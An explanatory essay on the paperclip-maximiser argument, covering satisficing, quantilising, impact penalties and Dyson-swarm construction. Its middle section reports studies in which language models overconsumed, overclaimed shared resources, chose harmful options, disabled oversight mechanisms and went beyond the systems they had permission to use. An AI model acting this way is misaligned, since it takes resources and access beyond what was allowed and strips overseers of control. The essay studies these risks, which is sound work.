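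The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, objects that people who fear AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and that being smart is not the same as wanting to dominate anyone. Bostrom's argument doesn't need a desire to dominate, only a goal with nothing to set against it. Jemal Young raises a more practical objection in a 2026 discussion on LessWrong, which is that the idea of maximising in order to reduce uncertainty has no empirical support so far. He points out that developers already train models to be helpful, a goal with no obvious finishing line, and that these models "stop just fine". That is a fair point about current systems, although they rarely have the opportunity to use many resources to become more certain.

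### Designing a machine that settles for less

The economist Herbert Simon observed that people rarely search for the best option and instead satisfice, choosing one that is good enough. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes a machine whose goal is met once its expected number of paperclips reaches nine. A 90 percent chance of having made ten meets that goal, so the machine neither makes more nor recounts the ones it has. Armstrong objects that a machine able to rewrite itself could easily reach the target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser does at least as well as a satisficer by the original measure, and becoming one may be simpler than working out a detailed plan.

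In an example from a reader of the post, Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would turn down the nine and take the ten, for an expected total of nine. Sally can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the coin toss.

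Other readers replied that a better satisficer would cap the count itself, so that ten paperclips are worth no more than nine. It would then have no reason to change itself. But this is the same as the capped machine, which has a reason to keep checking. Armstrong's design avoids the endless checking but does not specify which good-enough plan the machine picks. A machine of Armstrong's design would be satisfied with a 10^−100 chance of making 10^101 paperclips, since the expected number is ten.

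Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different rule, which she called quantilising. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the machine starts from a distribution of possible actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top tenth. This makes any remaining action at most ten times as likely as before, so the expected harm from relying on the machine is at most ten times that from relying on the original distribution. If a person would seize a steelworks once in a million decisions, the quantiliser would do so at most once in 100,000, whereas a maximiser would do so every time if that produced the most paperclips.

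This guarantee depends on the starting distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. Risk also accumulates, so that a one in 100,000 chance of failure per decision becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one failure over 100,000 independent decisions. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a reply to readers in Forethought's newsletter.

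A more basic objection is that quantilising may not remove the pull towards power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which Turner co-wrote, extends his results on optimal policies to quantilisers and other decision rules that don't maximise. Suppose a quantiliser faces his fork, with one final state on the left and three on the right. It treats all four states as equally likely choices and picks at random from the best two. For 12 of the 24 possible goals, the best two are both on the right, so it always goes right. For the other 12, it goes each way half the time, so no goal makes it favour the left. A distribution copied from cautious people might lean left, but that restraint would come from the people, and quantilising would weaken it.

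A penalty on side effects keeps the original goal but subtracts points when the machine changes other things. Turner developed one version, attainable utility preservation, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The designers give the machine extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. Before acting, it compares how well it could achieve each of them after the action with how well it could after doing nothing, and it loses points for any difference, whether an increase or a decrease. Seizing a steelworks would make the machine better at many things besides making paperclips, so it would lose points even if nobody had thought to forbid the seizure. In small simulated worlds, Turner's agents became more conservative and kept more options open.

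The main difficulty is choosing the size of the penalty. As with *c* in the checking example, a penalty that is too small still permits huge expansion, and one that is too large leaves the machine doing nothing useful. If the penalty covers only the machine's own abilities, the machine could also avoid it by building a second machine to do the expanding.

Developers may be unwilling to accept the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that weakening an agent's optimisation restricts all of its planning and execution, and predicts that the added safety won't justify this restriction. It is more favourable to short planning horizons, in which training ignores outcomes beyond a set time. Such training is close to the steep discounting in the table, and it also makes the agent less useful for work that takes longer to produce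 results.

### How language models behave when a task calls for moderation

The leading AI systems are language models, and nobody writes a utility function into them, so researchers can only infer from their behaviour whether they treat a goal as bounded. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this with four simple simulations that each rewarded balance or moderation. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in ten trials of 100 steps each. The models received the full history of the trial and a reward after every action.

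In the easiest simulation, each model had to keep one randomly fluctuating bodily quantity near a target by deciding how much to eat. Both models mostly succeeded, but problems appeared when there were two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both close to the target for about 40 steps, then began overfeeding one and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it raised its consumption by five units at nearly every turn, reaching 325 units in a single step, and ended almost 11,000 above the target.

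In another simulation, the model chose how to divide ten units per step between two stores. Adding to a store that was already large earned smaller rewards, so an even split was best. Claude 3.5 Haiku began sensibly in one trial, but from the eleventh step it put everything into the same store, and it finished with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but did not eliminate the failures. Even with that hint, GPT-4o mini ended one trial with 1,105 units in one store and 125 in the other.

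In the remaining simulation, the models harvested potatoes from a stock that regrew more slowly when it was small. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, while GPT-4o mini often took too little, letting the stock fill up and then repeating the same few harvests.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the failures systematically resemble the behaviour of runaway optimisers, and that the models were not simply losing track. The failures often followed competent play, when the models still had plenty of room for more text. But the resemblance to a paperclip maximiser is limited, because a paperclip maximiser does very well by its own measure, whereas these models lost rewards by overeating. A machine that was maximising reward would have stopped at the target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a language model, which learns by predicting how a text continues, may start copying the pattern of its recent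 actions. That would account for GPT-4o mini's cautious potato harvests as well as its runaway eating. They also suggest that training may favour adding up rewards linearly, which would be closer to the problem in the thought experiment. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose released the raw data from all their trials, but their paper shows selected failures without reporting how often they happened. As of July 2026, their research group, Three Laws, had posted no rerun on newer models, so it is unclear whether much stronger systems make the same mistakes.

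*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) tested moderation in a different setting, where agents requested shares of a common resource. Even when instructed to maximise everyone's welfare, agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini asked for far more than they needed. The average "overclaim ratio", a measure of excess claims, was 0.64 without a cap, 0.02 with a cap the agents couldn't see, and 0.07 with a visible cap. It fell to zero when the agents had both a visible cap and an instruction to request only what they needed. Agents couldn't aim for a cap they couldn't see, so the drop to 0.02 probably came from the rule itself and not from a change in the agents' goals. As a small side effect, making the cap visible raised the number of requests for exactly the capped amount from 2 to 16, in 256 decisions where an agent's need was low. These comparisons were made after the fact,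 and the model was not among the strongest of 2026.

A model can also fail to show restraint when it recognises the harm involved. *ManagerBench* (2025) gave models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, choices between meeting an operational goal and avoiding harm. Many chose the harmful option, although their harm ratings broadly matched those of human judges. The wording of the goal also matters. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes models that disabled oversight mechanisms after instructions such as "achieve your goal at all costs". The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reported that AI agents in safety evaluations that year also went beyond the systems they had permission to use in pursuit of a task.

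These results are evidence that a model can state a limit correctly and then fail to respect it, and that clearer instructions or outside rules can help. They are much weaker evidence about how a future system would use a planet's resources. A linear machine and a machine capped at a million paperclips behave identically until they have made a million, and experiments seldom give a model the means to approach that point. A more capable system might also have learned its goals through different training, or might recognise a test and show restraint until it ended.

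Researchers can test whether models stay restrained as the stakes rise. Forethought suggests training models on gambles with prizes below $1,000, then testing them with prizes of up to $100,000. It also cites early experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), in which language models learned caution at low stakes and it carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. Researchers cannot safely run the same test with a real opportunity to take over the world.

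## What a Dyson swarm is and how much power it could supply

To capture the Sun's whole output of about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, an AI would need one enormous surface, or many small ones, blocking every line of sight from the Sun to deep space. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, the collectors would have a total area of about 2.8 × 10^17 square kilometres. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, put the area of all the solar panels in Earth orbit at very roughly 0.1 square kilometres.

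Dyson's swarm of orbiting collectors has two main alternatives. A rigid shell is a single solid object around the star. A "Dyson bubble" consists of separate collectors so light that the pressure of sunlight holds them up and they don't need to orbit.

### Why a rigid shell fails

Nothing keeps a rigid shell centred on the Sun. If it slipped to one side, the nearest part would feel a stronger pull, but more of the shell would lie on the far side, and for a uniform sphere the two effects cancel exactly. Sunlight wouldn't push the shell back either, because the Sun shines almost equally in every direction. The total momentum of its light is therefore almost zero, and a shell that catches all the light gets almost no net push. A small nudge would set the shell drifting until it hit the Sun.

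Thrusters could hold the shell in place for a while. In his 2020 review, Wright considered a shell with the mass of Jupiter that uses the Sun's entire output to resist the pull of an equally massive planet one Earth–Sun distance away. He roughly estimated that the shell would use up its entire mass as propellant in about 200 years. If the planet were ten times as far away, the shell would last 10,000 times as long.

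The engineer McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found an exception to the centring problem. When two massive bodies orbit each other, a shell around the smaller one can, under certain conditions, stay in place without thrusters. This doesn't help with a shell around the Sun, which is the larger body in any such pair in the Solar System. McInnes also did not consider whether any material could bear the load.

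No known material could. A planet avoids falling into the Sun by moving sideways fast enough to keep missing it. A shell can't do this everywhere, because even if it spins, its poles stay still. It has to hold itself up by its own stiffness, like a dome, and thin domes buckle. To avoid buckling, the material needs a stiffness (strictly, an elastic modulus) of at least roughly

*E* = *GMρ* / *d*

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *ρ* the material's density and *d* the shell's thickness. For a shell 10 metres thick and as dense as water, *E* is about 10^22 pascals, which Wright puts at nine orders of magnitude beyond the strongest known material. The shell's radius doesn't appear in the formula, so building it farther out makes no difference. A shell 100 kilometres thick with a tenth of the density of water would need a material only about 10,000 times too stiff to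 exist, but at the Earth's distance it would weigh more than the Sun, and its own gravity would crush it.

### Collectors that orbit and collectors that float

A collector in free orbit avoids both problems. Its motion keeps it up, so it needs only enough strength to hold itself together, and if it drifts slightly, it enters a slightly different orbit. But fitting so many orbits around one star is difficult. Every orbit lies in a plane that passes through the Sun, so any two circular orbits of the same size in different planes cross at two points. Builders could avoid these crossings by placing each ring of collectors at its own distance, but the rings would still cross as seen from the Sun, so outer collectors would regularly pass through the shadows of inner ones.

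Shadowing makes a complete swarm more expensive than a complete shell. If the collectors have a total area *A*, and a sphere at their distance has an area *S*, then collectors in random orbits catch a fraction

1 − e^(−*A*/*S*)

of the light. Enough collectors to cover the sphere once would catch only 63 percent. Twice as many would catch 86 percent, and three times as many 95 percent. Wright found that the best use of a large amount of material is usually a swarm with several times the area of the sphere, at a smaller distance than a shell made from the same material.

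Floating collectors wouldn't need to cross paths. The push of sunlight weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does, so a collector light enough to float at one distance from the Sun would float at almost any other. The maximum mass is about 0.8 grams per square metre for a surface that absorbs light, which Wright's review compares to the thinnest gold leaf. For a perfect mirror it is about 1.5 grams, because reflected light pushes twice as hard. A complete bubble of absorbing collectors at the Earth's distance would have a mass of about 2 × 10^20 kilograms, a quarter of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Dyson's habitable layer, at two tonnes per square metre, is more than two million times as heavy for its area.

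However, nothing pulls a floating collector back if it moves. In *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, McInnes (2026) found that a small nudge makes it drift steadily, and that the drift accelerates very close to the star. McInnes also found that packing the collectors into a cloud dense enough to dim the light passing through it could solve this. Light pressure then weakens with distance faster than gravity does, so gravity pulls back a collector that drifts outwards, and light pushes out one that drifts inwards. The outer collectors receive less light, so they must be even thinner. McInnes adds that light scattered inside the cloud can upset the balance under certain conditions.

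### How hot the swarm would get

A swarm can't store the energy it collects for long. If it tried, the energy would build up until it broke the swarm's chemical bonds and then overcame the gravity holding the swarm around the star. In a steady state it has to radiate as much power as it absorbs, and this sets its temperature. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre of a black surface at temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10^−8 and *T* is in kelvin. A complete sphere of radius *R* around a star of luminosity *L* therefore satisfies

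*L* = 4π*R*² × σ*T*⁴

A swarm can lose heat only from its outer surface, because heat radiated inwards lands on other collectors. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre has to radiate about 1,360 watts, which takes a temperature of about 390 K, or 120 °C. The Earth is much cooler because it is a sphere, and radiates from four times the area of the disc of sunlight it intercepts. A swarm at twice the Earth's distance would have four times the area of one at the Earth's distance, so its temperature would be about 280 K. This explains why Dyson could put a comfortable habitat there.

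The temperature also limits how much of the sunlight can do useful work. A heat engine must pass some of its heat to something colder, and the coldest part of the swarm is its radiating surface. Wright showed that a swarm can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*/*T*₀ of the sunlight into work it uses internally, where *T* is the temperature of the radiating surface and *T*₀ is that of the Sun's surface, about 5,770 K. This is the Carnot limit, which also applies to steam engines. It assumes ideal devices that let light through in only one direction, so that no collector sends heat back towards the Sun. Wright also considered a less ideal engine that takes in heat at a finite rate, for which the limit is 1 − √(*T*/*T*₀).

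| Distance from the Sun | Temperature | Area, relative to a sphere at the Earth's distance | Useful work, ideal engine | Useful work, less ideal engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit | 630 K | 0.15 | 89% | 67% |
| Earth's orbit | 390 K | 1 | 93% | 74% |
| Twice the Earth's distance | 280 K | 4 | 95% | 78% |
| Four times the Earth's distance | 200 K | 16 | 97% | 82% |

If the collectors have the same thickness everywhere, the material needed grows with their area. Moving the swarm from the Earth's distance to four times that distance takes sixteen times as much material and raises the efficiency of an ideal engine by about three percentage points. Each halving of the wasted energy multiplies the material needed by sixteen, so Wright expects swarms to be small and warm.

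A builder with only enough material to catch a little of the Sun's light has even more reason to stay close, because the brighter sunlight more than makes up for a less efficient engine. By Wright's formula, the best position for a single collector is about 1.6 solar radii from the Sun's centre. A collector there would vaporise, so in practice the best position is as close as the equipment can survive.

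Dyson's colonists needed room-temperature living space, but machines might not. A swarm at Mercury's orbit has less than a twenty-fifth of the area of one at twice the Earth's distance and can supply nearly as much useful work. Its machinery would have to tolerate about 360 °C, which ordinary silicon electronics can't. Keeping part of it cooler would require extra radiators, and therefore more material. An AI that needed power but not living space would still have good reason to build a smaller, hotter swarm than Dyson's.

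### What the power could do

Most of the energy would end up as heat inside the swarm, whether it ran factories, farms or computers. Some could leave in a more useful form, such as a radio beam. Computing is a convenient way to measure the total energy, because there is a physical minimum to the energy it requires.

This minimum is the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing a bit means that a memory cell which could have held either 0 or 1 ends up in one fixed state. The cell becomes more orderly, so its surroundings must become less orderly by at least as much, which means giving off heat. The least heat per erased bit is

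*kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K this comes to 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Dividing the Sun's output by that figure gives about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

Wright's more careful calculation gives about 1.7 × 10^47. It subtracts the roughly 5 percent of the energy that an ideal engine can't use at that temperature, but adds a third because thermal radiation carries away more disorder per joule than heat flowing into surrounding material. The swarm would have to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, where a complete sphere reaches 300 K.

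Today's chips use far more energy than the limit. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and at full speed performs about 2.25 × 10^15 calculations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each calculation therefore uses about 4 × 10^−13 joules, some 150 million times the minimum for erasing one bit at 300 K. The gap per bit is smaller, because each calculation erases many bits. The Sun's entire output could power nearly 4 × 10^23 of these chips, which together would perform about 9 × 10^38 calculations a second.

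Chips might one day go below the Landauer limit by computing reversibly, which avoids erasing information and could in principle allow more steps for the same energy. Wright points out that reversible computers would still make errors and that correcting them produces heat, so the ability to get rid of disorder would still limit how much they could compute.

A computer at the Landauer limit does more computation per joule when it is colder, which favours a larger swarm. But the rate of computing grows only with the fourth root of the swarm's mass, so doubling the mass increases the rate by only about 19 percent.

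### Whether nested swarms would compute more

In Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls, the innermost layer of machinery would run hot on direct sunlight. Each layer further out would be colder and run on waste heat from the layer inside it.

Wright found that for computers at the Landauer limit, the inner layers add nothing. Suppose the inner layer is at temperature *T*₁ and the outer at *T*₂. Leaving out a factor that is the same for both, their rates of computing are

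inner layer: 1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₀

outer layer: 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁

The 1/*T*₁ terms cancel when the two rates are added, leaving 1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₀, the same total the outer layer would achieve alone. Any work the inner layer does leaves less for the outer one. With less ideal engines, the inner layer lowers the total because the energy passes through an extra inefficient step.

The result is different for machines that need a fixed amount of energy per operation, far above the Landauer limit. They turn their electricity into heat, which a colder layer can use to generate electricity again. Wright calculated that five layers, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, could together do useful work equal to about 3.6 times the Sun's output. This doesn't violate conservation of energy, because the same energy does work several times, at a lower temperature each time, before it escapes.

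Bradbury's design would therefore suit chips like today's better than perfect ones, although the size of the outer layers would limit how many were worth building. The 1,000 K and 300 K layers alone would supply about 1.5 times the Sun's output and have about three times the area of a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun. A third layer, at 100 K, would raise the supply to 2.2 times the Sun's output but would need some 240 times the area of that sphere. The 10 K layer would have to be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Improving the chips would be a far more efficient way to get more computing, and as they approached the Landauer limit, the inner layers would become unnecessary.

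### How long a swarm would last

Without maintenance, a Dyson swarm would destroy itself through collisions. *Ground to Dust* (Lacki, 2025) calculates that if the collectors move in random orbits, the average time before one hits another is roughly their orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky they cover. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, the paper puts this time at 0.16 years, or about two months.

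The wreckage would destroy the remaining collectors much sooner than that. Collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun move at 30 kilometres a second, and Lacki assumed that shattering one takes 100 joules per gram. At that speed, a fragment with less than a four-thousandth of a collector's mass carries enough energy to shatter it. The debris from the first collisions is mostly too fine to do this, but it blasts craters in other collectors, throwing out some pieces that are large enough. Each round of impacts therefore produces more projectiles. In Lacki's simulations, this chain reaction would wreck most of the swarm in about two days. That figure is only a rough estimate, because his model treats the swarm as uniform and gives every object the same strength.

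Lacki thinks that builders who wanted a swarm to last would use circular rings at different distances from the star rather than random orbits, with each ring tilted only slightly differently from its neighbours. Neighbouring collectors would then move in nearly the same direction, so any early collisions would be gentle. This arrangement requires most of the space in the swarm to stay empty. If the builders added more rings than could fit without crossing, the collectors would have to keep passing through gaps between one another, and every collector would need working engines and navigation.

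Even well-spaced rings would not stay in place without correction. Jupiter's gravity can gradually stretch a circular orbit into a long oval if the orbit is tilted more than about 39 degrees from Jupiter's. Collectors from steeply tilted rings would then cross the other orbits at high speed. Lacki estimates that Jupiter would destroy an unattended swarm at the Earth's distance in a few hundred thousand years. A swarm kept within 39 degrees of Jupiter's orbital plane would avoid the most severe stretching, but it would catch at most 63 percent of the sunlight, and Jupiter's slightly oval orbit would still disturb it.

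By Lacki's formula, the gravity of a swarm with the mass of Jupiter at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, as in Dyson's example, would also distort the swarm's own orbits in about 3,000 years. A swarm of the thinnest possible collectors could avoid this for billions of years, but very thin collectors are more sensitive to changes in sunlight. The Sun is slowly brightening, and Lacki calculates that this alone would blow floating collectors out of the Solar System within about 100,000 years if they did not adjust. His estimate doesn't cover the dense, self-stabilising cloud that McInnes proposed.

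Sparser swarms last longer, but not forever. *Dust to Dust* (2026) gives a collision time of about a million years for a sparse swarm of light-blocking screens at the Earth's distance from a star like the Sun, and warns that fragments could destroy the screens much sooner. The smallest such swarm in Lacki's calculations has about 340 screens, each as wide as the Earth, and blocks less than a millionth of the star's light. A swarm that captured a useful share of the star's power would be far more crowded.

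A swarm could probably supply enough energy for its own maintenance. A collector weighing a tonne per square metre could tilt to reflect sunlight in a chosen direction, changing its speed by up to 0.14 kilometres a second over a thousand years. Correcting a slightly oval orbit, with an eccentricity of 0.01, would take a change of about 0.3 kilometres a second. Jupiter would take tens of thousands of years or more to do serious damage, so steady small corrections could keep up with it. Collectors that passed close to each other could also use tethers to swing one another onto safer paths. A more drastic solution is to remove the planets. Lacki estimates that taking the Earth apart would need a few days of the Sun's output, and ejecting Jupiter a few decades' worth.

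Reliability is the harder requirement, because the control system has to work for as long as the swarm exists, and a denser swarm leaves less time to recover from a failure. Lacki suggests that self-replicating machines might meet this requirement by gathering wreckage and building new collectors from it. They would occasionally need fresh material, because sunlight blows the finest dust out of the system.

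A Dyson swarm is therefore an end state only in the sense that its power use would level off, because the Sun's output is limited. Its structure would last only while something maintained it. A paperclip maximiser would have a reason to maintain the swarm for as long as it helped make or protect paperclips. If the maximiser broke down or its goal changed, the collectors would eventually collide and break up into dust.

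## How long it would take to build a Dyson swarm

A paperclip maximiser building a Dyson swarm to capture the Sun's whole output could use the power from finished collectors to make more. The swarm would then grow exponentially, with most of the construction happening in the last few doublings. The building time would therefore depend mainly on the doubling time, which is how long the swarm takes to double in size, and less on the swarm's final size.

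### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that machines could dismantle Mercury in about 31 years and turn it into a Dyson swarm. They wanted to know how easily a civilisation could power the launch of probes to other galaxies. They say an unpublished analysis by Bradbury, who proposed the Matrioshka brain, inspired this part of their paper.

Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^23 kilograms, mostly iron and silicates, and sunlight there is more than six times as strong as at Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of this mass is usable and spread it over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, with an area of about 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometres. That gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They envisage large mirrors of much thinner film, supported by struts, that focus sunlight onto heat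 engines or solar cells. Collectors with this total area would catch only about 63 percent of the Sun's light if their orbits were random, but they think such losses hardly matter given how much power is available.

The calculation has four other inputs:

- Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
- One third of the sunlight that hits the collectors reaches the machinery on Mercury as usable power.
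- One tenth of that power throws material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into breaking chemical bonds and refining, or is lost.
- Material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbits.

The following sum shows what one square kilometre of collectors can pay for in a five-year cycle.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Sunlight on 1 km² at Mercury's distance | 9 × 10^9 watts |
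| One third arrives as usable power | 3 × 10^9 watts |
| One tenth of that goes into launching | 3 × 10^8 watts |
| Material launched, at 9 megajoules per kilogram | 33 kg a second |
| Usable half | 17 kg a second |
| New collectors, at 3.92 kg per square metre | 4.3 m² a second |
| New collectors in five years | about 670 km² |

Each square kilometre therefore provides enough energy to build nearly 700 more. Six cycles would multiply the original area by about 9 × 10^16, which is more than enough for the whole sphere. They would take 30 years, close to Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 31 years and 85 days.

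This calculation is slightly too optimistic, because it assumes that everything launched during a cycle starts operating when the cycle ends. If each kilogram instead starts operating a full five years after launch, the same inputs give about 36 years to launch Mercury's material and 41 to finish the swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure also covers only the dismantling of Mercury, so the last collectors would come into service some years later. In all these estimates, the swarm doubles every six to nine months and most of Mercury is dismantled in the last four years.

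Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details are not very important as long as the feedback loop works, and the arithmetic supports this. If each square kilometre of collector supplied enough energy to build only 67 more per cycle, a tenth as many, the swarm would take about 45 years. With a hundredth as many, it would take about 95 years. Even if each square kilometre supplied enough energy to build just one more every five years, the swarm would take around 280 years, which is still very short compared with the life of a star.

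The calculation leaves out the mines, refineries, launchers and repair robots, which would also have to multiply nearly 700-fold every five years. Armstrong and Sandberg address this with two general assumptions, that people will eventually be able to copy anything that occurs in nature and that any task people can perform can be automated. On that basis, they expect AI and self-replicating machines to be available within the next few millennia. The 31 years start only once a fully automated mining industry is running on Mercury.

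They call their engineering assumptions conservative. In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk on the same work, Armstrong explains that the daring assumption would be to rely on super-materials, which would make it unnecessary to take planets apart. "Conservative" fairly describes the collectors, which are heavy and crude, but it fits the automation less well.

### Whether Mercury could shed the heat

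Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core but don't calculate how hot the work would make the surface. Pulling the planet apart takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, its gravitational binding energy. If launching uses a tenth of the power and the rest becomes heat on Mercury, that heat totals about 1.6 × 10^31 joules. Released over the last four years, it averages 1.3 × 10^23 watts. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the surface would have to be about 13,000 K to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

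*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, considers the extreme case in which the Sun's entire output becomes heat on Mercury. The surface would then reach about 97,000 K. The most heat-resistant material the post mentions, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at around 4,000 K, while iron and silicates melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K.

If the machinery has to stay solid, its melting point limits how fast it can dismantle the planet. The table shows how long dismantling would take at different surface temperatures. The third column uses thequantummilkman's assumption that launching produces only as much heat as useful work, and the fourth uses Armstrong and Sandberg's split between the two. Both columns ignore that the surface shrinks as the planet is dismantled, which would slow the work further.

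| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate (watts) | Time if heat equals launch energy | Time if heat is nine times launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 | 50 years | 480 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.7 × 10^19 | 850 years | 7,600 years |
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |

Heat would not limit the early growth. thequantummilkman estimates that Mercury would reach its maximum heat about two decades into the process, after which the swarm could grow only at a steady rate. With the surface at 2,000 K and Armstrong and Sandberg's split, the planet could take in about 7 × 10^19 watts, which is less than a millionth of what the finished swarm would supply but more than three million times the world's present energy use.

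Refining the material in orbit would help, because only the launching has to happen on the planet, but it wouldn't be enough to keep to the original timetable. If the launchers' waste heat equalled a tenth of the energy they put into the material, finishing in four years would still heat the surface to about 4,300 K. If it equalled a hundredth, the surface would reach about 2,400 K. Spreading that smaller amount of heat over 40 years would lower the temperature to about 1,400 K, which is hot for machinery but below the melting point of iron.

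Mercury could not absorb the heat either. At the heat capacity thequantummilkman uses, 1.6 × 10^31 joules would warm the whole planet by about 100,000 K, and rock conducts heat so slowly that most of it would stay near the surface. A more promising idea in the post is to throw material only a few hundred metres up, where a passing satellite would catch it. The impact would heat the satellite, which could cool down in space. thequantummilkman does not calculate how large the satellite would have to be to survive the collision.

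Several of the other suggestions would need most of a swarm to exist already. With the Sun's full output, a builder could boil Mercury and collect the vapour, because at 97,000 K the average iron atom would move faster than the planet's escape velocity. A builder could also push on one side of Mercury with all of the Sun's light, which would bring its equator to escape velocity in roughly a decade. This is a version of Dyson's idea of spinning a planet until it flies apart.

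The simplest solution is to use less material. A collector light enough for the pressure of sunlight to hold it up against the Sun's gravity has a mass of at most 0.8 grams per square metre, about a five-thousandth of Armstrong and Sandberg's figure. A complete layer at Mercury's distance would need about 3.4 × 10^19 kilograms, or one ten-thousandth of the planet's mass. Even if half of the launched material were useless and nine tenths of the power became heat, Mercury could radiate that heat in about 40 years at 1,000 K. This estimate leaves out engines and transmitters, which would add mass. The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10^21 kilograms, about seventy times that of such a layer. Asteroids have very weak gravity and are spread out, so they can lose heat more easily than one planet.

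*3 stages of competition for the long term future* also calls it unlikely that anyone would disassemble Mercury. Its author, who replicated Armstrong and Sandberg's model, tried versions that used asteroids, placed the swarm much closer to the Sun or changed the construction time, but did not want to publish those results, partly out of concern about making Dyson swarms look easier to build.

The heat calculation is therefore evidence against building a swarm of heavy collectors within a few decades by refining material on the surface. It is much weaker evidence against building a swarm of thin collectors that quickly.

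### A small swarm around Mars

Mercury is also hard to reach. In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2021), then an undergraduate at the University of Edinburgh, compared the rocky planets as building sites and chose Mars. Entering orbit around Mercury takes a change in speed of 12.58 kilometres a second, against 2.83 for Mars. Mercury's surface temperature ranges from −170 to 449 °C. Most of its iron is in the core, and iron makes up only about 1 percent of its crust, compared with 14 percent on Mars. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that their first collectors might therefore have to use less iron.

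Smith's plan calls for factories on Mars to build more than 5.5 billion satellites and for electromagnetic launchers to put them into orbit around the planet. Construction could begin by 2040, and within fifty years the swarm would supply 18.35 terawatts, equal to the world's power consumption in 2019. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would pass that level in about a decade.

The main disadvantage of choosing Mars is weaker sunlight. A collector there needs about 15 times the area of one at Mercury to gather the same energy. Smith calculates a factor of 23, which is too high because it puts Mars at 1.88 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The correct figure is about 1.52, and 1.88 is the length of Mars's year in Earth years.

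The abstract of Smith's paper also gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77 percent of the Sun's output, but that can't be the share it captures, because eighteen terawatts is about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's power. The swarm would be a useful power station, but it would have to double another 44 times to capture all of the Sun's output, and a builder content with today's energy use would have no reason to continue.

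### How fast automated industry could multiply

In a self-replicating industry, machines make all the parts of more machines like themselves without human labour. No such industry exists, so researchers use existing factories, animals or physical limits to estimate how long one would take to double in size. Armstrong and Sandberg's timetable implies a doubling roughly every six and a half months for three decades.

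Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) divides the growth of automated industry into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Better workers, better-run firms and moving office workers into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots take over the physical work, and factories full of robots build more such factories. In the third, atomic-scale machines do the building. Growth would be faster at each stage, partly because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

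Forethought uses two rough methods to estimate that the early robot factories would have a doubling time of about a year or less. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces goods worth about half as much as its buildings and equipment. This suggests that physical capital could copy itself in two years, which skilful AI management might shorten to between six months and a year. The second starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so pays for itself in five months. New factories and very fast construction would raise the costs and free AI planning would lower them, which brings the estimate to about a year. Forethought trusts the second method less, and describes the whole piece as a rough note with conclusions it has limited confidence in.

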